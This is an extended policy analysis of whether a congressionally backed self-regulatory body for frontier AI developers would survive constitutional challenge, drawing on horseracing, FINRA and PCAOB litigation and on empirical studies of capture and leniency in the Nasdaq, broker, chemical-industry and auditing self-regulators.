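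### Who enforces the racing rules?

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, impose fines and sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can review a penalty afresh, but the statute doesn't let it decide whom to investigate or charge. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), Judge Duncan wrote for the Fifth Circuit that the enforcement powers were unconstitutional because investigating, searching and suing are executive acts, and the Authority could do all of them without the FTC's agreement.

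Duncan compared the system to a city that lets car enthusiasts with radar guns stop and ticket speeding drivers while the police review the fines. He argued that anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law. He also described a veterinarian who forgot to remove two buckets of a newly banned substance from his trailer. The Authority searched the trailer, fined him $5,000 and barred him for 14 months. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to hear his appeal.

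The Sixth Circuit disagreed in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC keeps ultimate control because it approves the rules for investigations and can review any penalty anew. The court left harder questions for a dispute over a particular enforcement action.

The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) defends that view with an easy case, the Authority's limit on how often a jockey may strike a horse. The Authority can enforce the limit by watching a video of the race. The FTC can watch the same video and make its own decision, so the department argues that the Authority has in effect only made a recommendation. The department adds that the Authority has never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction, and that since December 2025 an FTC rule has required the FTC's approval for either.

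Each side chose an example that supported its position, and an AI examiner's work would include both kinds. If an examiner reports that a model can break into a given system, a government laboratory with enough staff and computing power can rerun the test, much as an agency can review the race video. Demanding a developer's internal messages and questioning its engineers is more like searching the trailer, because an agency can't undo the search by reviewing the fine.

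### What *Consumers' Research* settled

The Supreme Court strengthened the legal position of private administrators in June 2025. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* it upheld, by six votes to three, a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) programme that subsidizes telephone and internet service for groups such as schools and rural hospitals. A private corporation helps run the programme. The Court found the corporation "broadly subordinate" to the FCC because it must follow the FCC's rules, anyone it harms can ask the FCC for a fresh decision, and the FCC makes the final decisions.

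A private body may therefore do a large share of an agency's work. But the ruling concerned a corporation that helped calculate and distribute subsidies, so it didn't settle how much control an agency needs over a body that investigates and punishes companies. The justices then told three appeals courts to reconsider their racing decisions. The Sixth Circuit again upheld the law, relying partly on *Consumers' Research*, while Duncan concluded that the ruling changed nothing. The Eighth Circuit had upheld the law in 2024 but hadn't ruled again by August 2026.

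In August 2026 the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to take the Fifth Circuit's case and resolve the conflict. No decision on that request was known by early December. If the Fifth Circuit is right, a federal agency must control each investigation by an AI self-regulatory organization, whereas under the Sixth Circuit's view it may be enough for the agency to approve the organization's rules and review its penalties.

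The racing Authority kept working throughout the lawsuits. It had published 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026, although an injunction still blocked enforcement in Louisiana, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*. An AI body could probably also operate during a lawsuit, but some developers might win exemptions while their rivals still had to follow its rules.

### Expelling a firm before the SEC looks

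Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, won the most important recent ruling against FINRA. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion for mistreating customers, including by charging them a $5,000 monthly account fee. Alpine appealed, so the expulsion didn't take effect. FINRA then accused Alpine of defying an order to stop the misconduct and began an expedited case that could have led to its immediate expulsion.

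On 22 November 2024 the D.C. Circuit blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine, a brokerage, until the SEC had fully reviewed the expulsion or Alpine's time to appeal had run out. The judges found that FINRA was likely breaching the private nondelegation doctrine, as Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains. A brokerage must belong to FINRA to deal with the public, so expulsion would probably have destroyed Alpine before the SEC could decide whether to overturn it.

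The ruling was narrow. Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024) notes that the majority didn't decide whether FINRA's officials need constitutional appointments. The third judge, Justin Walker, would have stopped the whole proceeding. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's broader claims, after the Justice Department told it that this was the wrong case for deciding them. A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA's Enforcement Powers* interprets this as a hint that the administration was waiting for a better case.

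Delay can hurt a person as badly as a firm, because the right to a fresh government decision is worth little to someone who waits years for it. FINRA barred Frank Black, the owner of a small North Carolina brokerage, for life. He appealed to the SEC in May 2019 and remained barred until December 2023, when the SEC set the bar aside because FINRA had produced some of its notes too late. In *Black v. SEC* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina noted that seven years of proceedings had returned Black to where he began.

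### Appointments and removal

The Supreme Court has applied the appointments and removal rules to a body that Congress labelled private. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), an accounting firm and an advocacy group challenged the PCAOB, the audit regulator that replaced the profession's peer review. The parties agreed that the PCAOB was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The Court held that the SEC had properly appointed the board's members. But the SEC could dismiss them only for serious misconduct, and the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. By five votes to four, the Court ruled that these two layers of protection left the president too little control. It struck down the limits on dismissing PCAOB members and left the rest of the system in place.

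Congress can't escape these rules by incorporating an agency as a company. Under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a corporation is part of the government if Congress creates it by special law to serve government purposes and the government keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The racing Authority isn't part of the government under this test because it was incorporated privately and the government doesn't choose its board. Duncan therefore ruled that its directors aren't officers, though he struck down their enforcement powers.

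Gulf Coast Racing, a Texas racetrack owner, has asked the Supreme Court to overturn that part of the ruling. In its petition, listed by Supreme Court Report, the company stresses that the Authority became a Delaware nonprofit only weeks before the Act passed. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* also argues that a private label shouldn't matter, since otherwise Congress could set up a private corporation to censor speech. The objection is strong, but the nondelegation doctrine partly answers it by requiring an agency to control the corporation.

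In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court explicitly overruled the 1935 precedent on which independent agencies had relied. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him," as quoted by Texas Standard.

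The ruling concerned a government agency, but challengers can use the same reasoning against a private enforcer. The Cato Institute's *Walmsley v. Federal Trade Commission* objects that the racing law gives the president no role in choosing or removing the Authority's officers. Thomas wants the same feature in an AI body, so his plan depends on courts continuing to treat the board as private. The more binding decisions the board makes, the easier it is to argue that it exercises the president's power and must answer to him.

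### Juries and interested judges

In 2013 the SEC accused George Jarkesy of misleading investors in two funds that held $24 million. An SEC judge heard the case, and the agency fined him $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury trial in federal court, because the charge resembled an ordinary fraud claim and the fine was meant to punish.

Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that Alpine and others have tried to extend the ruling to FINRA. FINRA maintains that it is private, and the Seventh Amendment's jury right limits only the government. But the nondelegation doctrine requires an agency to control a private body closely, and the closer that control, the harder it is to argue that the body's penalties aren't the government's.

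Whether an AI developer could be fined without a jury would depend on the kind of breach. Lying to an examiner about test results looks like fraud, and releasing an "unreasonably dangerous" model looks like negligence, so a large fine for either would probably need a jury. Failing to file a log on time has no obvious equivalent in common law. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let an agency fine employers for workplace safety breaches without a jury, and *Jarkesy* narrowed that ruling without overturning it. An order to hold a model until it passes a test isn't a fine, so it should raise less difficulty.

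Due process also bars a self-interested company from regulating its competitors. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit struck down a law that let Amtrak help write performance standards for the freight railways it competes with for track. The racing Authority survived a similar challenge. Five of its nine board members come from outside the industry, and the trial court found no proof that the directors had a financial interest in regulating competitors. A board of executives from five frontier developers would be much more vulnerable to this challenge, since each company could profit from delaying another's model.

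### The case against a FINRA for AI

The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional and that Congress therefore can't copy it for AI. In July 2026 the foundation filed a brief supporting William Kielczewski, who is contesting FINRA penalties that the SEC upheld (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). It asked the D.C. Circuit to void the SEC's order, arguing that FINRA's hearing officers enforce federal law even though neither the president nor any other constitutional officeholder appointed them.

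*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) extends the argument from hearing officers to the people who examine brokerages and write FINRA's rules. Morgan reasons that the president needs helpers, and that the Constitution requires Congress to take part in choosing the important ones but lets the president dismiss them. FINRA's staff help the SEC enforce the law without going through that process. He concludes that "the presidency can't be privatized", even if mixing public and private regulation would be good policy.

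The Justice Department replies that an agency may obtain "advice and assistance" from private bodies as long as it makes the final decision. *Sunshine Anthracite* and *Consumers' Research* both support this. The reply is convincing for rules, which the SEC must approve and can rewrite, but weaker for hearings. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the SEC's in-house judges were officers even though the SEC could review their decisions. FINRA's hearing officers do very similar work, so if the law treated them as government officials, the possibility of SEC review wouldn't excuse their lack of a proper appointment.

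No federal appeals court is known to have adopted the foundation's position on FINRA, and the Fifth Circuit rejected the equivalent argument about the racing Authority. Morgan also goes too far in saying that a FINRA for AI is impossible. The PCAOB survived a constitutional challenge in 2010 because the SEC appoints its members. Even if the foundation won, Congress could give an AI body the PCAOB's structure, but that body would lack the independence from the president that attracts Thomas to a private board.

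Several of these cases were still moving in early December 2026:

| Case | Main objections | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Racing law, Fifth and Sixth Circuits | Private nondelegation | Appeals courts split on enforcement; Supreme Court asked to decide |
| *Gulf Coast Racing v. HISA* | Appointments | Petition to the Supreme Court filed |
| *Alpine v. FINRA* | All four | Won protection from immediate expulsion in 2024; lost its broader case in a district court in April 2026 and planned to appeal |
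| *Black v. SEC* | Private nondelegation, appointments, jury, due process | District court dismissed the suit in March 2026 for lack of jurisdiction; the dispute is before the Fourth Circuit |
| *Kielczewski v. SEC* | Appointments | Before the D.C. Circuit, which hadn't scheduled argument by late July |

### Writing an AI statute that could survive

Nobody can guarantee that a statute will survive while the Supreme Court is reconsidering the subject, but Congress could avoid every defect that courts have found so far. The safest law would keep the board private and give the government these powers and duties:

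1. **Approve and rewrite rules.** No rule would bind a developer until the agency had approved it, and the agency could change it for any reason within the law's purposes. The Fifth Circuit accepted this breadth in the amended racing law. Thomas would limit the agency's edits to the subjects Congress assigns to the SRO, which should be safe if the limit covers everything the SRO regulates.
2. **Control investigations.** The agency could start, stop or take over any case, and it would have to approve subpoenas and lawsuits. The FTC now requires approval by rule, but a later FTC could repeal that, so Congress should put it in the statute.
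3. **Decide before a serious sanction bites.** The SRO could recommend a hold on a model, but the agency would order it. This follows from *Alpine*, because a month's delay may cost a developer sales that a successful appeal can't restore.
4. **Appoint the judges.** The head of the agency would appoint the people who decide contested cases, which answers the strongest part of the foundation's argument.
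5. **Take large fines to court.** A developer could then have a jury whenever *Jarkesy* required one.
6. **Keep rivals out of individual cases.** If only the board's independent members voted on these, a developer would find it harder to claim that competitors had judged it.

Congress should also be careful about how the first board is chosen. Thomas suggests that the statute could name the first independent governors. But Congress can't appoint officers of the United States (*Buckley v. Valeo*, 1976), so naming them would be a serious mistake if a court later decided that governors are officers. His alternative, a selection committee, is safer, particularly if private members hold most of its seats.

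These safeguards would slow down an AI SRO, which needs to change its tests quickly. The SEC lets minor FINRA rules take effect at once and lets some rules stand because a deadline has passed, but both practices look risky under the nondelegation cases. The agency overseeing an AI SRO could instead approve a general rule in advance, such as "pass the current cyberattack test", along with limits on how the SRO may update the questions, and keep the power to suspend an update at any time. Developers could still argue that a new question was really a new rule, so the limits would have to be specific.

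Holds must also take effect quickly. The law might give the agency three days to act on the SRO's recommendation and 30 days to finish a full review. Officials took Anthropic's models offline within days in June, so they can move that fast. But a three-day deadline would provide little oversight if the agency couldn't rerun the SRO's test, and a court might notice that the agency had approved every recommendation it received. CAISI's small budget is therefore a legal weakness as well as a practical one.

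In the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, summarizes a similar approach as "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". He also proposes that the regime expire after five years unless Congress renews it. Expiry would do more to limit capture than to answer constitutional objections, since an invalid delegation is invalid from the first day. A better precaution would be a fallback clause giving the agency enforcement power if a court struck down the SRO's. The rules and tests would then survive, as the racing rules did in the Fifth Circuit.

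### Why a voluntary body largely escapes

SAFA, as its founders plan it, needs none of this machinery. It would get its power by agreement, not from Congress, so there would be no federal power to delegate. Its directors wouldn't hold federal office, the president would have no claim to dismiss them, and a member that paid an agreed penalty would be keeping a contract. Antitrust law would still apply. According to Hoefer, the constitutional questions become serious when membership is compulsory.

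The same objections could arise without a law requiring membership. If Commerce barred any model that lacked a SAFA certificate and let SAFA decide who got one, SAFA's founders would control their rivals' access to the market, much as the large coal producers controlled hours in 1935. A law that adopted SAFA's standards "as amended from time to time" would have a similar flaw, because SAFA could change the law by revising its standards. The government could safely adopt a particular dated version after reviewing it, or buy only from developers that met it, because officials would make the decision in both cases.

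SAFA is free from constitutional challenge because it has no legal power to subpoena a developer, stop a release or fine a company that never joined, which also makes it weak. At most, its members could sign a contract promising to give examiners access and pay fixed sums for breaches, as some western utilities did in the 1990s. A court could enforce such a contract against Google, OpenAI or Anthropic for as long as it lasted, but not against Meta unless Meta signed.

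## Evidence on leniency and capture

A self-regulator can have all the powers it needs and still choose not to use them. Critics call this capture, meaning that an overseer serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. Outsiders can rarely prove it, because a year with few penalties might only mean that members behaved well. The clearest case is the Nasdaq stock market in the early 1990s, where federal investigators listened to dealers' recorded phone calls and took testimony from the self-regulator's officials.

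### The dealers who avoided odd eighths

FINRA's predecessor, NASD, owned the Nasdaq market and also policed its dealers. A scandal over the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices led the SEC to censure NASD in 1996. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded stocks and found that dealers almost never quoted 70 of them, including Apple, in odd eighths of a dollar, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, which kept the gap wide.

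Newspapers reported the finding that Nasdaq dealers avoided odd-eighth quotes on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the 27th, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and the average gap between buying and selling prices in those stocks fell by nearly half, according to *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994). Apple followed on the next trading day. The gap narrowed too quickly for lower dealer costs to explain it.

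Not every economist thought the dealers had colluded. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributed the avoidance to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to favoured dealers whatever prices those dealers post. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, built a model in which competition doesn't necessarily push the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices down to their costs when prices move in fixed steps. On the other side, Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied the link between the missing odd eighths and wider gaps, and disclosed that he was consulting for investors suing the dealers.

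The SEC had better evidence. Nasdaq dealers also traded on Instinet, a private system where quotes were anonymous and didn't affect the prices the public paid. There they used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks, and about 85 percent of their quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq. Traders testified that senior colleagues had taught them to quote only in even eighths if dealers in a stock normally kept 75 cents or more between their own buying and selling prices. Dealers who broke this convention could expect complaining phone calls, and some others refused to trade with them. Quotes in more than 80 percent of the domestic stocks in Nasdaq's main tier followed the convention. It evidently didn't require all the dealers to meet and agree to it, and the Justice Department found no evidence that they had.

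NASD officials knew about the convention four years before the newspapers did. At a meeting of the NASD's trading committee on 27 June 1990, one member described it as an "ethic", and two others said that narrowing a gap would prompt phone calls. The committee left the matter to a traders' association, which the SEC said had "the least incentive to address the issues effectively". In June 1992 a senior NASD official wrote a memo to its executives that described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure, and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices. The NASD didn't investigate. After the 1994 study appeared, it issued denials and commissioned economic research to discredit the findings. One of its contracts with an outside economist, though not necessarily for this research, let it block publication by paying $1,000.

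The association's structure explains much of this. Until 1996, its by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority on the board. In each district, members elected a committee that had to approve disciplinary cases before staff could bring them and then judged those cases. Market makers, the dealers who posted prices, dominated the committee that shaped the trading rules.

Capture didn't make NASD lenient with everyone. The SEC criticized its emphasis on policing the use of an automatic system for small orders. Market makers disliked the system because it forced them to trade at the prices they had posted. A captured AI body might likewise look strict while targeting developers that its leading members want out of the way, such as makers of open-weight models, and counting its penalties wouldn't reveal this.

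Self-regulation alone doesn't account for the laxity either. At least 3.6 percent of Nasdaq trades between February and December 1994 reached the public record late, against 0.09 percent on the New York Stock Exchange, which was also a self-regulator. Part of the difference probably came from the way the two markets worked, since Nasdaq's trades took place among hundreds of separate firms.

The SEC's settlement in August 1996 and NASD's reorganization changed who made the decisions. NASD moved its regulatory work into a separate company from the Nasdaq market, gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main board, and began to add professional hearing officers. The SEC also required dealers to display customers' orders that offered a better price. Michael Barclay and colleagues estimated in 1999 that these rules cut the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices by about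 30 percent. The dealers also paid roughly $1 billion to settle the investors' lawsuit. Because so much changed within three years, nobody can say how much the new board contributed.

Some of the old behaviour survived the reforms. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that odd fractions were more common when dealers could post quotes anonymously, which suggests that dealers still feared retaliation from rivals. The SEC, which had supervised NASD throughout, conceded that it too was responsible for overseeing the market, but two academics with a database of prices were the first to expose the problem.

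### Brokers who offend again

Studies of individual brokers cover far more people than the Nasdaq investigation but provide less evidence about the regulator. In a 2019 paper, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, to follow every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. They counted customer complaints that ended in a settlement or an award, regulatory penalties, criminal convictions and dismissals after allegations of misconduct. They excluded complaints that customers had dropped or lost.

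Seven percent of advisers had a misconduct record, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15 percent. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year, so about 72 of every 100 offenders either kept their jobs or soon found new ones. The new firms tended to pay less and to already employ more offenders.

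These figures reflect poorly on FINRA, which barred fewer than 300 people each year from 2020 to 2024. But they don't show that a government agency would do better, because the researchers had no comparable group of brokers under direct government supervision. They could measure repeat offending only because FINRA publishes the records, and an agency that kept its records private would appear to have fewer repeat offenders. Many of the recorded offences also wouldn't justify ending a career, since the median payment to a customer was $40,000.

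A broker can ask an arbitrator to remove a customer's complaint from BrokerCheck on the ground that it is false or clearly mistaken. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob collected 6,660 such requests and found that arbitrators granted about 70 percent of those they decided on the merits. Brokers who had won a removal were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, so the deleted complaints would have helped customers predict it. Customers who had already settled had little reason to attend the hearing and argue against removal, so arbitrators often heard only the broker's side. FINRA tightened the process in October 2023. In most such cases, a panel of three specially trained arbitrators must now agree unanimously to remove a complaint, and state regulators can take part.

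Honigsberg, Edwin Hu and Robert Jackson found in 2022 that some brokers with records of serious misconduct leave FINRA's jurisdiction and continue to sell financial advice under state or insurance regulators. A stricter FINRA might therefore push more offenders to regulators that supervise them less closely.

### Chemical plants that promised to improve

Voluntary bodies, which lack FINRA's legal powers, have a worse record on average. In 1988 the main American chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care, four years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on issues such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning, and reported their own progress to the association. In the early years no outsider checked the reports, and the association expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

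Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) used the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory of toxic releases to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulatory program, with other chemical companies in a sample of about 1,500 firms. They adjusted each plant's releases for toxicity, plant size and line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to join. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, although the industry as a whole was getting cleaner. King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

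Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied the years 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for initial differences between members and other companies. They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across their whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase equals roughly four years of progress. The correction depends on statistical assumptions that nobody can fully test, but two teams using different methods found no sign that the programme reduced pollution.

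The same two researchers got the opposite result for accidents. In a 2013 companion study, they estimated that Responsible Care cut accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent, which implies a fall from about 4.3 to 1.3. An explosion wrecks the owner's plant and stops its production, whereas pollution mainly harms the neighbours. The codes probably helped companies do what was already in their interest and were too weak to make them do anything else. AI developers' promises may follow the same pattern. A shared method for stopping hackers from stealing models would protect the company that adopts it, so it should work better than a promise to limit harm to strangers.

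Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. The EPA reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and fix them. The study covered industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to do this. Plants were more likely to keep the commitment if inspectors often visited them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with bad compliance records were the least likely to keep it. These results fit the idea that frequent inspections support employees who want to obey the rules, while explicit threats produce paperwork.

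Toffel and Short found in 2011 that plants which reported their own violations later improved, even though the EPA inspected them less afterward. This is mildly encouraging for NERC, which learns of nearly 80 percent of grid violations from the companies themselves, but the plants in the study still faced a federal agency with its own inspectors.

No known published study isolates the effect of NERC's own penalties. The standards became mandatory across the United States on one day in 2007, so there is no American comparison group. Ontario made its grid standards mandatory in 2002, so a researcher could compare utilities on either side of the border, although their markets differ. A better test might follow the same companies before and after NERC stopped fining them for minor breaches. There is even less research on AI, and most of the 2026 writing about a self-regulator for developers is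 legal or policy argument without new enforcement data.

### Auditors under two systems

Auditors of American public companies offer the closest thing to a direct comparison, because the PCAOB replaced the profession's peer reviews with its own inspections. Jeffrey Casterella, Kevan Jensen and Robert Knechel (2009) matched peer reviews of smaller firms with an insurer's malpractice records and found that criticisms by reviewers from competing firms helped to predict which firms would face claims over bad audits. The programme did much worse with the biggest firms, and critics often pointed out that none of them had ever failed a review.

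Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing public companies after the 2002 law. These auditors had worse records than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to be warned by the next auditor that they might go out of business. DeFond and Lennox concluded that the prospect of PCAOB inspection had driven out bad auditors whom peer review had tolerated. The same law also raised the cost of every audit and increased penalties for executives, so inspection may explain only part of the change.

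Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) made a cleaner comparison between foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect and those whose governments refused to allow it. Both groups had clients with shares on US exchanges. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and gave more warnings that a client might fail. Inspection by an outside public body thus seems to improve audits, but the study doesn't show that it works better than peer review, because the uninspected auditors worked under many different national systems.

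Inspection by a public body hasn't eliminated bad audits. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is presumably lower. The system the PCAOB replaced produced no comparable figure, and a regulator trying to avoid embarrassing its members probably wouldn't have published this one.

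### Weak rules, weak detection or weak penalties

Researchers usually observe how much misconduct remains, and different faults in a regulator can leave the same amount. Suppose a firm gains $10 million from a breach. The expected penalty is $1 million whether a regulator catches every breach and fines the firm $1 million or catches a tenth of breaches and fines it $10 million each time, so the breach is profitable in both cases. If no rule forbids the conduct, the expected penalty is zero however good the inspectors are, and the official record will show no violations.

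| Evidence | What researchers compared | Self-regulator against government? | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | The same dealers' quotes on two trading systems | No | Penalties: NASD knew and didn't act |
| Brokers' repeat offences | Advisers with and without records | No | Can't tell; detection worked well enough to create the records |
| Deleted complaints | Brokers who won removals and the average broker | No | Detection: customers lost useful warnings |
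| Responsible Care | Member and non-member plants, all under EPA rules | No | Penalties, and no outside check on reports |
| EPA self-policing | Plants with more and less government inspection | No, but it tests government backing | Detection |
| Small auditors after 2002 | Auditors that left the market and those that stayed | Partly | Detection and penalties |

Only the auditor studies come close to comparing an SRO with a public regulator. The broker studies show that misconduct persists under FINRA, but not that FINRA is more lenient than a public regulator would be. Responsible Care shows what happens when a voluntary body adds promises to existing law, but it provides little evidence about a supervised SRO that can fine its members.

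The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hiring more examiners wouldn't have fixed Nasdaq's prices, since NASD's officials already had a memo describing the problem. They needed someone who could open a case without the dealers' permission. FINRA needed better hearings to address its deleted complaints, and a larger fine would not have helped. For AI developers, weak rules may be the hardest fault to spot, because a body like SAFA would both write the tests and publish how many of its members' models had passed.

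### Public agencies can be lenient too

Defenders of self-regulation reply that critics compare it with an ideal government regulator. The SEC failed to detect Bernard Madoff's fraud for decades. Its inspector general found that the agency received six substantive complaints about him between 1992 and 2008, and that its staff never took the basic steps that would have exposed him. FINRA and NASD, which regularly examined his brokerage, also missed the fraud. At Davis-Besse, both government and industry inspectors overlooked the corroding reactor.

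Studies show that public regulators vary in strictness. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners inspect in turn under a fixed rule. Federal examiners downgraded a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners seemed to worry more about the local economy and had fewer resources in some places, but the researchers found no evidence that they were seeking jobs at banks. In 2019 Ben Charoenwong, Alan Kwan and Tarik Umar studied mid-sized investment advisers that Congress had moved from the SEC to state regulators. Customer complaints rose by 30 to 40 percent relative to advisers that stayed with the SEC, with the largest increases in states whose regulators had the least money.

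Defenders of self-regulation argue mainly that government lacks the expertise to regulate AI. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* flatly rejects the idea that anyone in government could design the rules. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, makes the more careful claim that existing government systems can neither detect the risks of advanced models nor judge whether the laboratories' safeguards are adequate (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). That fairly describes CAISI on its budget of $10 million a year. But Congress sets that budget, and the results for investment advisers suggest that spending more on a public regulator makes it noticeably better.

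A member of INPO's advisory board argued in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that peer review worked for reactors because the industry supplied the best experts, and that reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. He added that firms in other self-regulating industries act partly from fear of harsher rules, and that the US government now seems unable to intervene credibly in AI. He concluded that developers must build their own oversight. But in the model by DeMarzo and his co-authors, a self-regulator gets laxer as the government's threat fades, so the lack of a credible threat that leads the board member to call for industry oversight would also weaken that oversight.

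The public supervision that critics of self-regulation favor may also be lenient. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan wrote that Meta's experiments with governing itself from about 2018 seemed intended to forestall government scrutiny, and that jury trials later revealed it had concealed evidence of harm to children. She wants mandatory testing and independent public supervision. But she also says the executive branch has stopped enforcing the law against wealthy interests, which is a reason to doubt that it would supervise AI companies well. Not all of her proposals depend on the White House, since state attorneys general can sue and courts are already hearing cases against developers.

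### Steele's warning from finance

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026), published on 23 September 2026, makes the most direct use of financial history against an AI self-regulator. Graham Steele is a senior fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, and oversaw policy on banks at the Treasury under President Biden. He worries that officials responding to alarming news about AI agents will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. He would accept an SRO only as "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" (quoted in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation*, 2026).

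He was building on *Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026), in which the institute's president, Elizabeth Wilkins, had argued nine days earlier that fear of AI is no excuse for letting the companies govern themselves, and that workers and civil society need a place in the decisions. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) go further and ask Congress for a new expert agency. They think rules for a handful of frontier developers would leave out the cloud, data and search markets that AI depends on, which a FINRA for AI would not cover.

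The 2008 crisis supports Steele on the point that a supervisor is weaker when firms are free to leave. From 2004 the SEC supervised the parent companies of the five largest independent investment banks under a voluntary programme that they could leave. Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008 and had to sell itself to a rival, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September. Later that month the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme and said that "voluntary regulation does not work". A government agency ran the programme, so the failure can't be blamed on a private regulator. Members of SAFA would also be free to leave.

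The evidence doesn't show that an SRO's role should be small, though. FINRA does most of the routine examination of brokerages, and INPO's inspectors found the problems at Peach Bottom long before the NRC shut it down. The cases of Nasdaq, Responsible Care and the auditors are better evidence that somebody outside the industry must be able to see the same facts and act on them, however much of the daily work the private body does.

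An AI self-regulator's leniency could be measured from the start, which nobody did for FINRA or NERC. There are about five developers, so having two examiners take turns, as bank examiners do, would produce too few cases to compare. CAISI could instead retest a random fifth of the models the private body examined, without first seeing its results. If the private body passed models that CAISI failed, the two could investigate whether the cause was the test, the examiner or the decision about how to handle a bad result, and publish how often they disagreed.

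## Whether AI developers share a common fate

The usual explanation for nuclear operators' long cooperation with INPO is that they have an especially strong reason to police one another. INPO's first chairman recalled that after Three Mile Island the utilities realised an accident at any American plant would affect every other plant, and he called each licensee "a hostage of each other licensee". This is the theme of Rees's book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. If he is right, a chief executive who presses another company to fix its plant also protects his own.

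Whether SAFA could rely on the same motive depends on which features of the nuclear industry produced it. An outsider can look for six of them in any industry:

- **Few firms.** Each company can watch the others, and none can expect its neglect to go unnoticed.
- **Similar technology.** A fault at one company suggests that the rest have it too, and they can all use the repair.
- **Visible failures.** Companies can't press a colleague about problems they never hear of.
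- **Blame that spreads.** Customers, investors or officials punish the whole industry for one company's accident.
- **Little direct competition.** A company gains nothing when another stumbles, so it can afford to help.
- **A regulator able to shut everyone down.** The worst outcome for each company then depends on the worst performer.

These conditions may not be enough. James Ellis, a former INPO president, also credited a single strong leader, William Lee, and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory.

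### What one company's accident costs the others

Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured how blame spreads among American chemical companies. They searched newspapers for industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000 and kept 92 that injured or killed someone. For each of 735 firms with chemical operations, they used roughly the previous year's share prices to estimate how the firm's shares normally moved with the market. They then added up the daily differences between actual and expected returns over the five days after an accident. For example, if a share normally matches the market but falls 0.5 percent on a day the market rises 1 percent, the difference for that day is −1.5 percentage points.

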